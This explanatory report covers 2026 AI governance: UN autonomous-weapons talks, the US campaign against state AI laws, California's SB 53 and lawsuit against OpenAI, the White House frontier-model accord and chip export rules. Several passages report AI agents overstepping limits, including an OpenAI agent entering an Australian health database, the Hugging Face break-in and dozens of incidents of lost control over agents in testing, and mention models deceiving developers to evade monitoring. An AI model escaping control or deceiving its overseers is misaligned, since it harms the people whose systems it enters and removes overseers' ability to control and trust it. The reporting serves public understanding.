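On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen speech, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each strike. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that the decision followed 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

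The United States had wanted a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. It did not get this slower timetable, but the agreement could still be nonbinding, especially as Russia has also resisted binding rules. Guterres had hoped for a finished treaty by 2026 but got a promise to start writing a treaty, or possibly a declaration.

These talks work by consensus, so Washington could probably have stopped the decision. Trump's diplomats may have thought his refusal in Shenzhen didn't cover weapons. Or they may have judged it easier to weaken a text from inside the talks than to block one and take the blame. Their counterproposal fits the second explanation a little better.

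### What Washington signs

| Text or process | Legal force | US decision |
|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | None | Did not sign |
| Members of the UN panel, February 2026 | Panel has no powers | Voted against |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | None | Endorsed |
| European call for safety measures, September 2026 | Binding, if adopted | Did not join |
| Incident channel with China, September 2026 | No treaty | Agreed |
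| APEC texts, November 2026 | None | Agreed |
| Autonomous weapons rules, November 2026 | Undecided | Went along after proposing a weaker process |

The United States has accepted no binding rules in this period. It also turned down the Paris statement and the UN panel, which imposed no legal obligations, so an objection to binding rules can't fully explain its record. Both give the UN a permanent role in AI generally. The texts it accepted either leave each government in charge of its own policy or involve one other government that has something to offer in return.

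A less principled explanation is that the United States agreed to international texts when it had something to gain. It wanted India in Pax Silica when it signed in Delhi, and it wanted a trade truce with China when it went along with the APEC texts. France had nothing comparable to offer in February 2025, when the administration was three weeks old and had barely begun to write its AI policy. Seven cases are too few to separate the two explanations, and both probably contributed.

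Britain chairs the Group of 20 in 2027, and on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists the subjects of his "Manchester Compact" as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. A delay to the compact could therefore delay the British law.

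Going by the record, Trump could sign a general sentence about human control, since Bessent says Trump already agreed to something similar with Xi for military decisions. Agreeing to disclose incidents would be harder but might still be possible, given the channel with China. "Independent checks" would be a problem if someone outside the United States carried them out. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Security Council in September that Britain wanted a single set of global standards, which is close to what Kratsios keeps rejecting. An American refusal wouldn't necessarily end the compact. When the United States boycotted the Group of 20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration without it.

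### The case against global governance

The administration's first argument, based on sovereignty, is that a UN body Americans did not elect and cannot remove should not decide what American companies may build. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary from an American think tank, treats this as the main message of the 2025 speech. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied that regulation remains up to sovereign states, which is legally correct (NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*).

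Vague principles agreed between governments do become laws in other countries, and American companies must obey those laws to sell abroad. A more careful defender of sovereignty would cite this indirect danger as a reason to stay out of international talks. But staying out doesn't protect companies from foreign laws, and Washington loses a chance to influence them. The EU's AI Act already applies to American companies that sell in Europe, and the EU passed it without needing a UN agreement.

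The complaint about slow bureaucracies is stronger. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute that is not hostile to the UN, wrote that many of the UN's procedures date from "an era of telegrams". The best evidence is the autonomous weapons talks, where diplomats took 13 years to agree to start writing rules. In that time, AI went from labelling photographs to running hacking campaigns. But some of the delay comes from the countries that complain about it, because any member can hold up a consensus. The UN can also be fairly quick when it doesn't need every member's agreement. Its scientific panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack about two months after the attack.

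Kratsios made a more unusual argument to the Security Council, saying that heavy regulation "incentivizes centralization" and makes it more likely that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He didn't spell out the steps, but presumably only the largest companies and governments can afford to comply with heavy rules, so they gain power. Badly designed rules do carry this risk. The argument is less persuasive for the most advanced AI, which a handful of companies already dominate with hardly any international rules. Altman and Amodei also fear that one company or country will have too much power, and for that reason they want governments to agree on safeguards.

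Another risk is that rivals could shape the rules to their advantage. Many countries have an equal vote in the General Assembly, and China is courting them with training programmes, cheap models and its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Washington could end up bound by standards that suit Chinese companies or help justify Chinese censorship. Russia made much the same argument about Western states in the 2025 debate. Its delegate complained that they were overrepresented on the Security Council and might impose their own rules, and asked who would decide which uses of AI are responsible.

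The usual answer is that US absence makes it easier for China to capture international AI rule-making. Modern Diplomacy's *China Proposes World AI Organization as U.S. Skips APEC Summit* pointed out that Xi was the center of attention at APEC in 2025 after Trump left early. The administration would reply that it is working through alliances like Pax Silica and exports of American AI instead. That may well succeed commercially, but an alliance against China can't set safety rules for Chinese laboratories, and an accident there could affect the United States too.

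### The case for it

Harms that cross borders are the simplest reason for international rules. On the day of the Security Council meeting in September 2026, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Australia is a close American ally, but it had no say in how OpenAI tested the agent, and the US-China incident channel doesn't entitle it to a warning. Bengio told the Council that AI working outside human control is a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026)).

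The best reply is that very few countries have companies capable of causing this kind of accident. OpenAI is in California, so American law could have required it to contain its agents without a treaty. If the United States and China each controlled their own laboratories well, most of the danger to Australia would disappear. This is a good argument against giving a 193-member body authority over everything, but it doesn't do much to justify leaving things as they are, because it depends on strict rules in two countries, and the president of one says he opposes them. It also gets weaker as capable models become free to download, since a careless operator could then be anywhere.

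Axios (2025) raised the related concern that the United States may be outside any global agreement for dealing with an AI disaster. Other countries would also suffer, because an emergency plan that excluded the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, would not reach the people most able to switch off the system that caused the emergency.

Competition is the other reason. Suppose two laboratories would each like to spend three more months testing a model for dangerous behaviour. If only one waits, it loses customers, investors and perhaps its lead, so both release early, although both would have preferred that everybody wait. A government can solve this within its own borders by requiring every laboratory to run the tests, but solving it between countries requires governments to agree. The slowdown that Amodei and other executives called for in September has the same problem,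 because a company that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the executives' fears overblown.

Trump also sees AI development as a race, but he concludes that the United States should not slow down. He told the UN that whoever masters the technology first wins. If he is right, an agreement is worth signing only if cheating is hard, because a country that kept its word while the other cheated would lose everything. Supporters of international rules don't have a complete answer to this yet. Bengio acknowledged in 2025 that countries may not trust each other and that agreements need to be verifiable, and he said the necessary software and hardware were still in development.

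That leaves agreements in which a country would gain little by cheating. Amodei's suggested first step, a ban on using AI to build biological weapons, is one such agreement, because an engineered disease could easily spread back to the country that released it. The ban is also close to the cause Trump chose in 2025, when he offered American leadership, international verification and a role for the UN.

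## Trump's campaign against state AI laws

Trump can keep the United States out of an international agreement by refusing to sign it, but he has no similar power over a law that California has already passed. He has been trying to get rid of state AI laws since 2025, with little success. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no statute against them, and no court appears to have struck one down at his administration's request.

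Trump does not mention state laws in the published quotations from Shenzhen, so the link between his remarks and his campaign against those laws comes from context. ABC News came closest to making the link when it related his refusal to his view that current American laws go far enough, but that view concerns American law in general. His officials use similar language at home. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that the Justice Department argued in a Minnesota case that a state law could stifle AI. Of the two versions of Trump's words, only the one with "robust" would cover strong state laws.

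### Who can override a state law

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law because the US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme when the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, as it did in 1978 when it barred states from regulating air fares. Courts can also find that a federal statute preempts state law even without an explicit provision, either because nobody could obey both laws or because Congress has regulated the subject so fully that it left no room for state regulation.

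A federal statute can bar states from adding rules of their own, as the air fares law does, or set a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage. Much of the current argument in Congress is about which of these a federal AI law should do.

A president acting alone has weaker tools. He can have the Justice Department sue a state, attach conditions to federal money, or tell agencies to use powers they already have. All three depend on existing law. Judges decide the lawsuits, Congress sets the terms of federal funding to states, and an agency can preempt state law only if Congress gave it that power. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has made this objection at every stage of the campaign. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes him as writing that the president lacks authority "to 'eliminate'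 state laws or to ban state AI regulation".

### The Senate's 99-1 vote

The first attempt to block state AI laws was in Congress. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, revised the moratorium for the Senate and tied it to broadband funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove it.

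The 99 votes for removal make the Senate look more united than it was. Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had collapsed and the moratorium was plainly going to lose. Blackburn led the effort to remove it, yet in March 2026 she released a draft bill that would preempt conflicting state laws. She objected to stopping the states before Congress had put any protections in place, and some of the other 98 probably did too. The vote is good evidence that senators opposed a moratorium without federal protections, but weaker evidence that they opposed preemption itself.

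Trump raised the subject again in November 2025, writing that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI. Republican leaders looked for a way to add preemption to the annual defence bill but did not find one. On 11 December, Trump signed executive order 14365.

### What the December 2025 order has produced

The order, as published in the Federal Register, gives three reasons for acting against state laws: fifty different regimes make compliance hard, especially for start-ups; some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws reach beyond the state's borders. The order assigns tasks, most with deadlines, to several parts of the government.

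| Part of the order | Due | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | 10 January 2026 | Began on 9 January; has opposed laws in Colorado and possibly Minnesota |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; probably still unpublished |
| Notice barring listed states from some broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Missed; still missing in late September |
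| Conditions on other federal grants | No deadline | No known example |
| Communications regulator's disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Apparently waiting for the list |
| Consumer regulator's statement on preemption | 11 March 2026 | Draft published for comment on 1 July |
| Proposal to Congress | No deadline | Published on 20 March |

The design depended on the second row, the Commerce Department's list of state laws. Baker Botts, a law firm, explained before the deadline that the department was meant to identify particular laws, which the Justice Department could then challenge. The list would also determine which states lost broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) deadline would run from its publication. In February, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, tried to influence the list by asking the Commerce Secretary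 to consider their own states' AI laws, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026).

The list was not published by its deadline. In a 22 June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026), Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, found that only the Justice Department had met its own deadline. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast named an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement as the main federal attempts to override state laws. It did not include the list, which suggests that the list had still not appeared.

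The attorney general set up the task force in a memo of 9 January, with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. The order suggests arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the order also allows any other argument the attorney general finds.

Both arguments are hard to win. On interstate commerce, the Supreme Court in 2023 upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in tight pens, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. An AI company that objects to California's rules for models sold there has a similar problem. The preemption argument is difficult because there are very few federal regulations about AI models that could override state laws.

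In November 2026, the Justice Department created a second task force with a similar name to coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). It is meant to go after people who misuse AI, whereas the January task force goes after states.

The order threatens the "non-deployment" money in a $42 billion federal programme to extend fast internet access. This is the money states may have left over, after paying for their networks, for things like mapping and lowering prices. Up to $21 billion is at stake, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). The Commerce Department was going to publish general guidance on spending it in March, together with the notice about AI laws, but neither had appeared by 29 September.

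As a result, states with no AI laws at all were waiting for their money alongside California. Six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, wrote to complain. No state was paid for most of 2026, and a threat to withhold money works best if the states that comply get theirs.

The order also tells agencies to see whether they can attach conditions to other grants. A state that already has an AI law could keep it but would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period. This might be the most effective provision in the order, because a governor could sign such an agreement without asking the legislature to repeal anything. It is also legally risky, because courts expect Congress to state the conditions on federal money clearly, and Congress has never made giving up an AI law one of them.

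The order calls on the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, to use that ban against state AI laws. The argument is that if a state requires a company to change a model's truthful answers so that they don't disadvantage some group, the company would be deceiving its customers by giving them false answers. The state law would then conflict with the federal ban and have to give way.

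The argument works only if a state law requires falsehoods. A law against discriminatory hiring software mostly doesn't, because a ranking of job applicants isn't true or false in the way a date of birth is. A prediction that an applicant will quit within a year is closer to a factual claim, so the argument may have some force in a few cases.

On 1 July the FTC voted 2-0 to seek comments on a draft statement. According to Broadband Breakfast, the draft uses Colorado's AI Act as its example of a state law that is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed that law. EPIC told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law. Even a final statement would only be the agency's opinion, which a judge could reject.

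Under the order, the proposal for Congress may not recommend preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to the proposal, and nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from opposing a child safety law in court.

### Colorado and Minnesota in court

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 is the only state law that the order mentions. It covered AI that helps make important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a flat. Companies that built or used these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", and those that used them also had to assess the risks and tell people when AI was involved.

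Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI law on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, an argument the order had not named. The same day Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices to the public. EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

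Jung calls this the task force's first win and writes that the court "fully blocked enforcement". Broadband Breakfast reports that Colorado rewrote the law before any court had ruled. Both can be right if the judge only approved a pause that both sides had agreed on. No judge decided that the law was unconstitutional, so the case doesn't bind other states.

It is also unclear how much Washington influenced the change. Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators had already postponed it once before Trump's order. The lawsuit probably sped up a change that many people in Colorado already wanted.

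Minnesota resisted and has done better so far. Its new law allows fines of up to $500,000 per violation for companies whose AI tools let users make nude images of real people. All but one of the state's legislators voted for it. xAI sued just before the law took effect on 1 August. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Justice Department backed the company later that month, arguing that Minnesota had gone much further than federal law.

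On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's law against nudification apps while xAI's lawsuit continues. He found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm and had waited too long to sue, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026). He left the free speech question for later and called the constitutional issues complex, so Minnesota could still lose. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota thinks some of the law's wording goes too far, but objecting to one state law does not imply support for federal action to override the others.

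### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, more directly addresses concerns about the most advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The law applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This threshold measures computing power and not ability, so a very capable model could fall below it if its developer trained it efficiently. The heaviest duties are for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must:

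- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally

Covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

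The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and the state can't block a release just because it dislikes the company's plan. A company could therefore comply with a mediocre plan, as long as it published the plan and followed it.

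Each part of Trump's order can be tried against this law:

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53. If it did, its best argument would probably be about free speech. The order singles out state laws that make developers disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment, and SB 53 is almost entirely about disclosure. The argument has some support from a 2024 ruling, in which a federal appeals court sided with Musk's company X against a California law that made social media companies report on their content policies. California could answer that safety test results are more like a list of ingredients than an opinion about hate speech.

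**The Commerce list and the broadband money.** California hasn't lost money over SB 53, because the Commerce list doesn't exist. The state had a separate dispute in November over the conditions on broadband funding. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the state took $1.4 billion to build networks despite warnings from consumer advocates, who feared for its telecom rules, including the net neutrality law that makes internet providers treat all traffic alike. California wrote to the Commerce Department that the terms did not override state laws, but the administration gave this little weight, according to *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026). If the dispute goes to court, the result may show how far Washington can use broadband grants against state laws, including AI laws.

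The FTC's theory is a poor fit for SB 53, which requires companies to publish documents and report accidents but doesn't require them to change their models' answers.

A federal disclosure standard from the FCC would cover much of what SB 53 covers, and in principle this part of the order threatens that law most directly. But the FCC is supposed to act after the Commerce list comes out. It would also have to explain why its authority over telephone, broadcasting and internet networks extends to AI models.

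No federal measure has affected SB 53 so far, and only Congress could clearly override it. The law makes some allowance for federal action, since California can let companies meet its incident reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to the Californian law, and Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the two closer. She signed it in December 2025, days after Trump's order. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

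### California's suit against OpenAI

States can also act against AI companies under laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump's speech in Shenzhen, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. He calls the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

Bonta relies on two old legal ideas, unfair competition and public nuisance. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. A public nuisance is something that interferes with rights the whole community shares, such as polluting a river or blocking a road. Bonta argues that developing dangerous models without enough safeguards is also a public nuisance.

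The complaint's most specific allegation is that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) also reports that Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any profits from the practices, and $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The penalties could be large, because courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled, and ChatGPT has a great many users in California. If each undisclosed incident counted as one violation, the penalties would be trivial.

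OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. He also said that OpenAI has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This defence is more relevant to whether OpenAI is unusually careless than to whether it told the public the truth.

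Xinhua's account of the complaint doesn't mention SB 53, California's main AI safety law, although it would have been the obvious law to use. This may be partly because of how SB 53 defines a critical incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 may therefore not have required a report of the Hugging Face incident, the best-known AI safety incident of the year. Bonta could still use SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a breach of another law as an unfair practice.

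The suit would be hard to block through federal preemption, because the leading federal bills would leave state laws of general application in place, and both of Bonta's claims rest on such laws. If he wins, a judge in San Francisco could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which would be fairly strict regulation of AI development, at least for one company, without any AI statute.

### The bills in Congress

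By the spring of 2026 the administration had turned back to Congress. On 20 March the White House published its legislative framework, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and for preemption of state laws "that impose undue burdens". EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

Several proposals were circulating by the summer. Blackburn's was the most explicit about preempting state laws. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, proposed making the federal government's centre for AI testing and standards permanent and having it help agencies write voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this could let agencies occupy the whole field and preempt state laws by implication. That seems unlikely, since courts rarely find that voluntary advice displaces a binding law.

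The most serious attempt was the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. For three years, it would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models, but not how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A commission of House Democrats said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Even Anthropic, one of the companies it would have freed from state rules, wanted courts to read any preemption narrowly.

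Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect minors, set conditions for their own purchases of AI, and regulate the businesses and people who use it. Minnesota's ban would have a fair chance of surviving. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be at risk because they mostly cover risk transparency and incident reporting. They might survive if "new" refers only to obligations that states add later.

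On 19 November, the day of Trump's speech in Shenzhen, Trahan published an explanation of the bill that called for "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in place those that protect people more. This is nearly the opposite of Trump's aim, which is to replace strict state rules with a light national standard.

A federal floor would also be hard to apply, because it isn't always clear which law protects people more. Suppose Congress required a full incident report within ten days. New York's 72-hour deadline is faster, but a report written in three days may include less detail about what went wrong. OpenAI's lawyers and New York's would disagree about which rule is more protective, and a judge would have to decide.

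The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes in January 2027. Its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it with Democrats in control of both chambers. A bill that only preempts state laws would have very little chance of passing. Trump could veto a bill that sets minimum federal standards and lets states go further, and Democrats won't have the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. Unless the two sides compromise, state laws will remain the main binding rules for AI developers in the United States, and the administration will have to keep challenging them one at a time.

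### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of a national standard most often argue about cost, saying that a start-up with ten employees can't follow the legislatures of fifty states. This was a reasonable complaint about Colorado's original law, which covered businesses that merely used AI to screen tenants or job applicants, but it is a weak one about SB 53, whose main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. California's and New York's laws have also become more similar, and a developer that reports incidents within 72 hours will usually meet both states' deadlines.

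Fairness between states is a better reason. A company is unlikely to build one model for California and another for Ohio, so a California rule about how to develop models affects people in Ohio, who are represented in Congress but can't vote for California legislators. For the same reason, a rule about training a model makes more sense at the national level than a rule about how a landlord in Denver may use one.

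The federal government also has classified information that testers may need to determine whether a model can help build a biological weapon. A state emergency office can't easily get that information. California also can't make an agreement with China on what counts as a serious incident.

These are good reasons for a federal law, but they don't justify removing state laws before there is one. Roll Call (2026) reported that supporters of regulation in Colorado, California and Texas said in February that their states should go ahead while Washington takes its time. Texas is a Republican state, so this isn't only a Democratic position. The states' record on privacy also counts in their favour. Congress has discussed a general privacy law for decades without passing one, while about twenty states have written their own. If Congress had banned state privacy laws while promising a national one,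 most Americans would still have no general privacy law.

State laws can also give Congress something to copy. The FRONTIER Act's three areas overlap heavily with what California and New York already regulate, and federal legislators can now check whether what companies have published under SB 53 is useful. The drawback is that everybody is subject to the experiment, and a badly written law in a large state can do damage for years before anyone repeals it. Colorado's experience is moderately reassuring, because the state rewrote its law before it had much effect.

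The officials who enforce state laws don't seem to want to regulate AI alone. On 24 September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework for AI development immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*, 2026). They want a national standard that protects the public from unchecked AI development. Trump has also been asking for a national standard, but in his order he asks for one that burdens companies as little as possible.

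## Federal controls: the White House accord and chip export licences

Trump's administration is fighting state AI laws, but it also constrains AI companies itself. It has persuaded six of them to accept audits of their safety controls, and it requires licences for many sales of advanced AI chips abroad. The audits depend on the companies' promises, but selling a chip without a required licence can be a crime. The newest licence rule took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed anything to control or stifle SI.

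### The accord of 29 September

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which SpaceX had bought earlier in the year, signed the White House accord on frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build models and rent out much of the world's computing power, did not sign. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* reports that Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, attended the White House meeting.

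The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", according to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). These are presumably the internal controls, internal audits, external audits and board scrutiny that Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* mentions.

Banks have worked this way for decades. Suppose a laboratory has a rule, known as an internal control, that two engineers must confirm the test computers are cut off from the internet before anyone starts a hacking test. The attack on Hugging Face began in a test, so this kind of control matters. The company's own auditors would pull the records of fifty tests and check whether two engineers had confirmed the isolation each time. An outside firm would repeat some of that work, and the directors would hear about failures from someone other than the people who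 ran the tests.

Auditors can check whether a company followed its procedures. They will find it much harder to judge whether the procedures are good enough, because there is no agreed way to show that a frontier model is safe. AI auditors do not yet have an equivalent of the accounting standards, developed over many years, that financial auditors use to check a company's books.

On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before there is a common standard to audit against. This may do little harm, since an auditor needs some weeks to learn how a company works. But a company that chooses its auditor before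 the standards exist could choose a firm that is comfortable with what the company already does.

If the companies also pay their auditors, as is normal in finance, the auditors will have a reason to keep them happy. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Congress responded with a law that created a public body to inspect auditors and made executives personally responsible for certifying their companies' accounts. The accord uses the terms of financial auditing but has no public body to inspect the auditors.

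### Why it is voluntary, and the pressure behind it

The accord does not create legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Congress did not pass it, and no agency issued it as a regulation. None of the published accounts mentions a fine or a procedure for deciding that a company has broken its commitments. Calling the accord "morally binding" amounts to much the same as saying it has no legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

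A company that broke its promises could still be sued. The Federal Trade Commission has long treated a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and has acted against companies that ignored their own privacy policies. States have similar laws, and California has already accused OpenAI in a lawsuit of misleading the public about safety. If a laboratory advertised its outside audits and then hid what the auditors found, California might well be the first to sue. It would then be enforcing Trump's accord, even though he opposes its AI laws. Shareholders of a listed company such as Meta could sue too. All of these cases would require a specific public claim that turned out to be false, so a company can reduce its legal risk by making vaguer promises.

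The most obvious pressure on the companies is the threat of a law. Webindia123 reports that the signatories left open the possibility of later legislation, and Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, a team of auditors is a smaller burden than having to ask permission before each release, so the companies have good reason to show that voluntary audits work.

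Federal contracts, export licences and data centre permits give the government further leverage. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive was at the White House for the accord. The two events may be unrelated, but every signatory had seen that a company could lose its federal customers in a dispute with the president.

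Informal pressure of this kind has drawbacks that a statute would not. Under a statute, companies know in advance what they must do, and a court can check whether the government is applying the law fairly. A president can pressure a company for reasons unrelated to safety, or stop as soon as he loses interest. The accord may also depend more than a law would on the people who made the promises, and one of the executives at the September meeting, Huang, had left his job by mid-November.

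A second voluntary arrangement, for government review of frontier models, supports an executive order of 2 June 2026. The administration had not published the arrangement by early September. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems. Outsiders can't judge whether companies are keeping their commitments without knowing what those commitments are, though some secrecy is reasonable because a public test for bioweapon skills could teach people something about bioweapons.

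How voluntary the accord remains will depend largely on who writes the standards due in January and how officials use them. If the companies write them, Basu's "police yourselves" will be about right. If officials write them and then treat companies that fall short as unreliable suppliers, the signatories will face something close to regulation, without the public comment period and right of appeal that normally come with it.

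### What the November chip rule covers

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. But the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the licensing system, had decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in a data centre abroad.

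In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had already closed a related gap by telling exporters to keep seeking licences for chips going to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent. The guidance covered a Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia, but not a Malaysian-owned one with Chinese customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), deals with the second case. Press summaries of it differ. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) leads with renting and then describes a separate restriction on exports. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on sales to data centres, but wrongly places those data centres in countries under American arms embargoes. The data centres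 can be anywhere, and their customers are based in the embargoed countries.

The rule controls remote access to chips by restricting their export, without redefining renting as an export. A supplier needs a licence to ship a chip if it knows that a data centre will use the chip to give a large amount of computing power to a company that is based in one of those countries or has its ultimate parent there. The group has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, and the rule adds Macau. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.

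The rule also applies after delivery, and here it comes closest to regulating chip rental itself. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting large numbers of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator must get a licence at that point.

"Large" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H200 manages about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is then:

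12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

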